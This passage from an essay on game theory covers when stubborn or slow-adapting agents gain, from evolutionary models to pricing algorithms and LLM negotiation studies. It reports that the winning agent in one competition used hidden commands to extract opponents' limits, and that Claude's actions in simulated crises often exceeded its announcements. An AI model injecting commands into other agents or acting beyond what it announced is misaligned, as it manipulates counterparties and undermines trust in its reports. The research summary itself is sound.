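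Firms with larger distortions would do worse, and a firm would lose by underestimating the price. The theorem shows that some distortion is useful in nearly every game, but it does not show that any particular bias, such as overconfidence, is always useful.

### Partners who can't see the type

In all these examples, the partner knows what kind of agent it faces. If it doesn't, it can only respond to what agents usually do. An overconfident firm that produces 4.2 then faces a rival that still produces 4, and selection removes it because it earns 15.96 while accurate firms earn 16. A population in which all such firms produced 6 wouldn't last either, because each would gain by cutting back, as hosts did when they shared a pool of partners.

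The economists Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved in 2007 that when agents can't observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium of the game with its real payoffs. In the quantity game, that means both firms produce 4.

In the division game, it is much harder for stubbornness to get started when partners can't tell which agents are stubborn. If nearly everyone demands 5, the first agent that always demands 6 gets nothing. If partners recognised it with probability v and then gave way, it would average 6v, so it would spread only if v were above 5/6.

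Greedy demands can still survive if they are already common. Suppose a third of the population always demands 6 and the rest always demand 4. Members of both groups average 4, while a newcomer demanding 5 would average only 3.33. Greed persists here because most people already demand only 4, even though nobody can tell the two groups apart.

In practice, partners usually have some idea of whom they face. Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which agents observe each other's preferences imperfectly, and the population still doesn't converge to pure payoff maximisers. In the quantity game, if rivals recognise a firm's fixed output half the time and otherwise assume the usual one, selection takes output to 4.8, the same as for hosts whose partners adapt half to them and half to the average host.

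Partners can also learn about an agent from how long it holds out, which gives flexible agents a reason to pretend to be stubborn. Abreu and Sethi (2003), in *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, model this kind of bargaining and let evolution determine how many bargainers are really stubborn. They assume that rational bargainers incur a penalty for their more sophisticated behaviour, and find that a stable population must include some stubborn agents, however small the penalty.

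In the division game, if everyone were responsive and split equally, an agent that always demanded 5 would get the same deals without the payoff loss that comes with being responsive. That loss might also slow the drift that undermined the equal split in Dawid and Dermietzel's simulations. If it were 0.1 a meeting, responsive agents would do better than agents that always demanded 5 only when more than one agent in 40 demanded 6.

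Stability in Abreu and Sethi's model also limits which stubborn types can coexist and how common each can be, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. In an earlier version of the paper, Abreu and Sethi (2001) reported some stable populations that agreed immediately and others that lost everything they were bargaining over. Stubborn agents were most common when almost nothing or almost everything was lost, so their numbers alone are a poor guide to how much a population loses to conflict.

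### One population or two

Extortion strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma reward a partner's cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile, while keeping most of the gain. They have the same problem as stubborn demands, because two extortioners get nothing from each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, examined whether extortion could evolve despite this.

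In one of their examples, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, and extortioners always gain twice as much as their partner. An extortioner earns about 2.29 a round from an unconditional cooperator, who earns 1.14. Two unconditional cooperators earn 2 each. A population with only these two strategies settles at 20 per cent extortioners, and both strategies then earn about 1.83. The share is the same as in the division game, but only by coincidence.

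Other strategies can break up this mixture. One is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates only if both players made the same move in the last round. It cooperates fully with its own kind, so it does better as it spreads, whereas extortioners do worse. When Hilbe and colleagues simulated evolution with every strategy that depends only on the last round, selection favoured extortion only in populations of about ten or fewer. An extortioner in such a small population meets other extortioners less often, because it can't meet itself.

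In larger populations, extortion can still help cooperation to emerge. Extortioners and constant defectors all earn nothing from each other, so extortioners can become common among defectors by chance. Win-stay, lose-shift can then replace them. Tit-for-tat is slightly better than extortion at helping cooperation to emerge in this way.

Stubborn agents have better prospects if they belong to a separate population from their partners. Suppose sellers only ever bargain with buyers. A stubborn seller gets 6 from a responsive buyer however many other sellers are stubborn, so stubbornness doesn't become less profitable as it spreads among sellers. It becomes less profitable only as more buyers become stubborn. On either side, stubbornness pays only while fewer than 20 per cent of the other side are stubborn.

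This can also favour the side that evolves faster. If stubbornness starts out equally rare among buyers and sellers, the faster side will be the first to become more than 20 per cent stubborn, and stubbornness will then stop being profitable on the other side. The same thing happened in Bergstrom and Lachmann's model when both species started out mostly generous.

To see when the slow side would win, Hilbe and colleagues used Damore and Gore's arrangement, in which each host has its own symbionts. They simulated 40 hosts with 20 symbionts each and kept the same costs and benefits as before. All hosts and symbionts began by cooperating unconditionally. When both species evolved at the same speed, both ended up defecting. When symbionts evolved 200 times as fast as hosts, they gained at first by defecting, but the hosts then evolved extortion and the symbionts returned to cooperating. The hosts'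 average payoff rose above 2, the payoff each side would get from full cooperation, and was more than ten times the symbionts' average.

This lasts only if hosts change slowly. Once its partners cooperate, an extortioner could earn even more by always defecting, but its partners would then stop cooperating. A host species that quickly switched to always defecting would therefore lose its advantage.

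The hosts in Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) did adapt, going from cooperating unconditionally to extorting. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund therefore overstated the case when they wrote, in an earlier version of the paper, that the host does better "to be pigheaded and refuse to adapt". The hosts gained because selection acted on each change after the symbionts had responded to it, as in Frean and Abraham's model.

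### Whether slow learners earn more

Slow agents can also help a population where every agent has the same role. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 agents who all played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another. Cooperating cost 0.5 and gave the partner 1. Each agent's strategy consisted of its reciprocity, the chance that it cooperated after its partner cooperated, and its forgiveness, the chance that it cooperated after its partner defected. After every set of games, each agent adjusted both probabilities in the direction that would raise its own payoff fastest if nobody else changed. Its learning rate determined the size of the adjustment.

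When all the agents had a learning rate of 0.2, they ended up always defecting and earned almost nothing. When their rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, they approached generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and here forgives about half of defections. They earned about 0.5 each, close to the maximum.

As with Frean and Abraham's symbionts, an agent benefits from cooperating only if its partner's responsiveness is greater than c/b, which is 0.5 here. Responsiveness is the partner's reciprocity minus its forgiveness. The agents started with random strategies, and only about one in eight was that responsive, so at first every agent gained by reducing both its reciprocity and its forgiveness.

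Fast learners soon became near-constant defectors. Among defectors, forgiveness lowers an agent's payoff, but reciprocity barely does, because partners rarely cooperate. Slow learners who had started with high reciprocity had barely changed by then. They then lost their forgiveness but kept most of their reciprocity, so other agents could gain by cooperating with them. As more agents became reciprocal, the gains from cooperation grew, and the population gradually moved to generous tit-for-tat. When everyone learned at the same rate, no agent kept enough reciprocity to start this process.

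Wolfe and Plotkin tested when differences in learning speed mattered. A population that started with varied learning rates still reached cooperation when they gave every agent the same low rate after forgiveness had disappeared. Introducing varied rates only at that point did not prevent defection in a population that had started with equal rates. Slow learners therefore help early on, by preserving strategies that fast learners abandon.

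Learning slowly helps an agent only because others learn faster. If every agent learned at a tenth of the speed, the population would follow almost the same path to defection but take about ten times as long. Varied learning rates are not essential for cooperation, since populations with equal rates also came to cooperate when the agents' strategies changed slightly at random. In populations of ten agents, the results were mixed.

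Selection will keep slow learners only if they earn at least as much as the fast learners around them; benefiting the population isn't enough. Wolfe and Plotkin don't compare the two groups' earnings, but their payoff formula suggests that whether slow learners meet this condition changes over time.

Slow learners probably earn less at first. An agent that still forgives half of all defections loses 0.25 a round against constant defectors. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would take about 100 steps to stop forgiving them, compared with three at a rate of 0.39.

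Slow learners who have kept their reciprocity may then do better for a while. Two agents with nearly complete reciprocity and almost no forgiveness earn about 0.25 a round from each other, while a defector earns less than 0.002 from either of them. This could make up for the earlier loss, but fast learners can earn the same once they become reciprocal, and slow learners who started with little reciprocity don't have this advantage.

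The difference in payoff between fast and slow learners disappears at generous tit-for-tat, because an agent playing that strategy gives every partner the same payoff, whatever the partner does. This result does not resemble the Red King effect.

Selection would therefore not favour slow learners once the population was cooperating, and it might remove them if they lost more early on than they later recovered. Competition between populations would tend to preserve them, because populations with varied learning rates earn far more than those that end in defection. Wolfe and Plotkin fix each agent's learning rate for life, so their model can't be used to determine which effect would be stronger.

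Wolfe and Plotkin disturbed populations that had reached generous tit-for-tat by moving some of the agents to slightly different strategies. All the agents returned to full reciprocity in each of 500 simulations with varied learning rates, while no agent did in any of 500 simulations with equal rates. A cooperative population could therefore lose its slow learners with no immediate effect on its payoffs, but then be unable to recover from the next small disturbance.

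## Choosing how fast one's own agent learns

Selection may remove slow learners even when a population would benefit from them. But the owner of a software agent can decide directly how quickly the agent adjusts, what goal it pursues and whether it ever gives way.

### Why a pricing algorithm might learn slowly

Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, study two firms that each choose a learning rate for a pricing algorithm. Each firm can charge a high or a low price, with these payoffs in their main example:

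| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Charge high | 8, 8 | −3, 9 |
| Charge low | 9, −3 | −1, −1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and charging the low price is the equivalent of defecting.

Let x and y be the probabilities that the first and second firm's algorithms charge the high price. Each algorithm changes its own probability in the direction that raises its firm's current profit, so

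dx/dt = −(γ1/2)(2 − y)

dy/dt = −(γ2/2)(2 − x)

until the probability reaches zero. The firms choose the learning rates γ1 and γ2 once, at the start. Both algorithms end at the low price whatever the rates are, but the firms earn profits along the whole path, with later profits counting for less.

The first firm's expected profit at any moment is −1 − 2x + 10y + xy. Lowering its own x raises this profit, which is a reason to learn fast. But the profit depends far more on the rival's y, and a lower x makes y fall faster, because switching to the low price gains the rival 2 when the first firm's price is low and only 1 when it is high. A firm that learns quickly therefore makes its rival move towards the low price sooner.

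Askenazi-Golan and colleagues start both algorithms at a probability of 0.9, with a discount rate of 1. If the rival's learning rate is 1, the first firm's best rate is about 0.91. By the formulas above, choosing 0.91 instead of 1 raises the firm's average profit of about 2.52 by less than 0.002. A much faster or slower rate reduces profit more noticeably, to 2.31 at a rate of 4 and 2.36 at a rate of 0.25.

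The firms gain more when both slow down. Each firm's best learning rate depends on the other's, and when both use a rate of about 0.48, neither can gain by changing its own. Each then earns about 4.29, compared with 2.52 if both learn at a rate of 1, because prices take twice as long to fall. Customers pay higher prices in the meantime, even though neither algorithm learns to collude.

Slow learning benefits a firm only because it prolongs the period before both firms reach the low price. This differs from Stackelberg leadership, which would gain a firm nothing in this game because its rival would charge the low price whatever the leader did. A leader that committed to the high price would earn −3 instead of −1.

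The result depends on how undercutting affects the rival's incentive to undercut. Suppose the payoff for undercutting a high-price rival were 11 instead of 9. Undercutting would then gain a firm 3 against a high price and 2 against a low one, so prices would be strategic substitutes. A firm that cut its price sooner would benefit both from the cut and from slowing its rival's move to a low price. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that under strategic substitutes a higher learning rate is always better, whatever rate the rival chooses. No pair of rates is therefore an equilibrium unless there is a maximum rate, in which case both firms would choose it.

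Under strategic complements, moderate learning rates can provably be an equilibrium. This requires that a low-price firm lose enough when its rival also switches to the low price, and it holds only for some starting points. The equilibrium rate is proportional to the discount rate, so firms that discount the future half as much learn half as fast.

Brown and MacKay's online sellers differed in how often they could change prices, whereas these firms differ in how far they move at each moment. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues also announce results from ongoing work on other games. They say that learning rates can determine which equilibrium the players reach in coordination games, and that each side always wants to be faster in zero-sum games. Near any stable equilibrium, firms also prefer to learn faster, which suggests that a firm free to change its rate partway through would speed up towards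 the end. They have not yet published the proofs, though the first two results would fit what happened to Bergstrom and Lachmann's species and to the players of the coin game.

### Giving an agent the wrong goal

An owner can also make an agent hard to sway by misinforming it. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) consider people who each tell a no-regret learner what they want and let it play for them. These people often do better by lying to their learner than by telling it the truth.

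One of their examples is a quantity game. With the numbers scaled up to match the earlier game, the price is 24 minus total output and each unit costs 12 to produce, so profits are the same as before. Each owner tells its agent what a unit costs, and the agents then learn to play the equilibrium for the costs they were told.

| Costs the owners report | Outputs | True profits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 (the truth) | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
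| 9 and 12 | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| 9.6 and 9.6 | 4.8 and 4.8 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

An owner who reports a cost of 9 gets exactly the Stackelberg leader's result. The owner's agent overproduces because the reported cost is too low, and the other agent cuts back. If both owners can lie, both report 9.6 in equilibrium and end up worse off than if they had told the truth.

In the previous section, firms that overestimated the price gained only if their rivals knew about the mistake. Here the rival's agent has no information about the false report. It keeps facing the same high output and learns to respond to it. But the owner must leave the report uncorrected, because correcting it would eventually return both firms to 4.

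Lying doesn't always hurt owners as a group. In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, one player has a strategy that is best whatever the other does. By misreporting its payoffs, that player can make its agent use a different strategy, and the other agent then responds in a way that benefits the player more. When both owners misreport, both do better than if both had been honest. In games like matching pennies, an owner can gain by being the only one to lie, but if both choose their lies optimally, they earn the same as if both had told the truth.

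### Telling a language model to hold firm

Owners of language-model agents usually give their instructions in words. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Every agent bargained with every other over the price of a chair and the terms of a lease and a job offer, in about 120,000 negotiations. The researchers used another model to score the instructions for warmth and dominance.

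When they reached a deal, dominant agents got more and warm agents got less. But warm agents reached deals significantly more often, which earned them more overall in negotiations over several issues. Dominance had no clear effect on the chance of a deal, so it isn't quite the same as refusing to move. The agent that claimed the most value used hidden commands to make its opponents reveal what they would accept, instead of relying on refusal.

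Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to win, but that cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse. This is partly because the competition ranked agents on the impression they left on their opponents as well as on what they won. Entrants also wrote their own instructions, and those who asked for warmth may have written better ones in other ways.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents in a market for real goods. Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them with no further human involvement. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel, and the one whose deals were honored produced 186 deals.

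Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold (p = 0.43) or on what buyers paid (p = 0.778). Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Controlling for asking price reduced the difference to about $1, which was not significant (p = 0.275). The asking price may therefore matter more than a general instruction to bargain hard, though people who asked for more may also have had better things to sell. Stubbornness was probably less likely to work in this market because an agent that met a stubborn partner could look for another. The market was also small, with an average price of about $20, so a real effect of a dollar would have been hard to detect.

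Imas, Lee and Misra got a different result in *Agentic Interactions*, where people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold for them in an experimental marketplace. Who wrote the instructions mattered at least as much as the information and code the agents shared, and often more.

Specifying an agent's patience may be more useful than specifying its toughness. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models playing a buyer and a seller, and told them how much each side's payoff would shrink with every round of delay. Liang and Xu could attribute some of the variation in how the agents divided the gains to features of their design, and these patience settings accounted for 90 per cent of that part. An owner who would lose a lot from delay can tell an agent that the loss is small, much as Kolumbus and Nisan's owners misreport their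 costs. But each agent also knew the other's setting, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a partner doubted it. The best setting also varied with the agent's role and the model.

Nearly all of these negotiations ended in agreement, but they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory. The delay wasted between 21 and 34 per cent of the possible gains, depending on the patience settings.

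Instructions also control a language model's behaviour less firmly than ordinary code would. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) compared simulated freight carriers that were coded with ones played by language models given the same personas. With tough personas, the coded carriers reached agreement 4.4 per cent of the time and the language models 63 per cent. The models apparently ignored the point at which they were supposed to walk away. With a persona that was meant to concede as a deadline approached, the coded carriers always agreed, but the language models agreed only 72 per cent of the time.

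Choosing a model also means choosing some degree of stubbornness, because models differ in how firmly they bargain by default. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) classes Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as "anchor-and-hold" negotiators, and other agents as refusers, which open high and soon end talks without a deal. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people scored between 0.64 and 0.72 on an index of rigidity, compared with 0.008 for GPT-4.1-mini as a buyer and 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini as a seller.

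### A few agents that never change

Experiments on conventions test immovable agents more cleanly, because the researchers fix the agents' behaviour in code. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) formed groups of 24 or 48 language-model agents. In each interaction, two random agents each chose one of two names, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last few interactions. Once a whole group was using one name, the researchers added agents that always used the other.

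An agent that knew the whole group's behaviour would keep the old name as long as most of its partners used it, so a minority could not make it switch. A minority has more influence when agents have short memories. Suppose each ordinary agent uses whichever name most of its last five partners used. If a quarter of the group always uses the new name, about 10 per cent of the others will have met at least three such partners in their last five interactions. They switch, and as the new name becomes more common, others switch too. Under this rule, a committed minority of about 17 per cent is enough to convert a large group. With longer memories, the required share rises towards half.

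The thresholds in the experiment varied far more than this rule suggests. With one model, a single committed agent in a group of 48 was enough to change the name the group used, while with another the committed agents had to make up 67 per cent of the group. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned one of the names even without any committed agents. The threshold depended heavily on which name the group already used, because interactions among the agents tended to favour one name over the other.

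Later work found similar differences. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) estimated that in large groups of one DeepSeek model, committed agents had to make up 3 per cent of the group to switch it from one word to another, and over 63 per cent for the reverse. For some pairs of words, no number of committed agents was enough. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested committed minorities of up to 40 per cent in groups based on nine open models. The minority succeeded at 20 per cent with two models, at 30 per cent with two and at 40 per cent with three, and failed at every size with the other two. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was between 21 and 25 per cent.

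These experiments show that agents that never change can lead agents that adapt, but not that the unchanging agents can get a larger share of the reward. Both names earn the same reward, so agents lose only the reward from some failed matches when they switch.

Bin Tareaf's bargaining tests are more relevant to unequal shares. In an ultimatum game over 100 points, the model Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even offers of 10 points when it would have got 40 by refusing. Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2 rejected almost every offer, even though they got nothing by refusing. A stubborn demand would always have worked against Qwen3-8B and almost never against the other two models.

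### Proving that software will not move

A learning partner can discover that an agent is stubborn by dealing with it. But a partner that looks ahead, or meets the agent only once, may have to rely on what the agent says. In *Profit is the Red Team* (2026), partners treated a cap on what an agent could pay as non-negotiable, even though the agent had only claimed to have one.

Partners that believe such claims encourage others to make them. Suppose an agent in a ten-round division game says it can't accept less than 6. Its partner can take 4 in every round, for a total of 40, or hold out for one round. If the claim is true, the partner then gives way and gets 36 in total. If the claim is false and the agent backs down after that round, the partner gets 54. Holding out is better on average unless more than about 78 per cent of such claims are true.

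Language models' announcements can be poor evidence of what they will do. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at intermediate levels its actions exceeded its announcements 70 per cent of the time.

Software has one advantage over Schelling's obstinate negotiator, because a partner may be able to check what code is running. *AI Identity* (2026) describes remote attestation, in which protected hardware produces a cryptographic proof that an agent is running specific, unmodified code. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a system in which a public program controls everything that goes into and out of a private agent, and the hardware signs each response to prove that the program was in place. The system was designed for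 safety rules, but the public program could also contain a rule to reject any share below 6. The partner could then verify that limit without seeing the rest of the agent's strategy.

A rule in code also suits this better than a fixed prompt. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes checking a fingerprint of an agent's instructions, model and tools before the agent runs. This would reveal any change to the instructions, but the freight negotiations suggest that a model might make concessions even under unchanged instructions. The checks also run only in a simulation, and they don't cover the machine on which the agent runs.

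Most language-model agents are harder to check than this because they call a model on a provider's servers. *VET Your Agent* (2025) considers protected hardware, compact mathematical proofs of a computation, and having several parties repeat the computation, and concludes that none is enough for such agents today. Protected hardware, for instance, would require the provider to change how it runs its models. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) adds that even an agent with a valid hardware proof can acquire new tools without anyone noticing.

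Even a perfect proof covers only the program running now. The owner might replace it tomorrow, or open a second negotiation through another agent. To rule this out, the owner would need something like the bet Schelling's house buyer made, such as a deposit the owner forfeits if they accept less than 6 by any route. The partner might also send an agent that can't read proofs and always demands 6 itself.

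In the learning-rate game, a firm benefits from learning slowly even if nobody else knows its rate, because the rival's algorithm responds to prices. An owner likewise benefits from giving its own agent false reports even if nobody else knows about them. Verification matters most when an owner wants the partner to give way before the partner has had time to learn.

### When every owner does the same

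Suppose two owners each send either a stubborn agent, which always demands 6, or a responsive one, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are the same as in the population model, so each owner wants to do the opposite of the other. If they can't coordinate, in equilibrium each sends a stubborn agent 20 per cent of the time.

Owners may not choose independently, however, because many will buy an agent from the same company and leave its settings alone. If all of that company's agents demand 6 and all other agents are responsive, its customers average 6(1 − m), where m is the fraction of their dealings that are with each other. If the company's agents were responsive too, its customers would average 5. Stubborn settings therefore benefit them only if m is below one sixth. A company with a larger share of the market would serve its customers better by making its agents responsive, or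 by having them recognise each other and split equally.

The result of everyone making the same choice depends on the game. Two owners who misreport their costs in the quantity game both lose, while two firms that choose slow pricing algorithms both gain at their customers' expense. Rules against stubborn agents might therefore help the owners in the quantity game, but the pricing firms would have no reason to want them.

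In *Position*, Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025) treat the design of agents as a game between their owners and argue that a mediator should steer it towards better outcomes for everyone. In the division game, a marketplace could do this by splitting the total equally whenever two demands were incompatible. Every owner would then have a reason to send a stubborn agent, but two stubborn agents would get 5 each, so nothing would be lost. However, the marketplace would have to know how much there was to divide, and owners would have a reason to hide part of it if they could.
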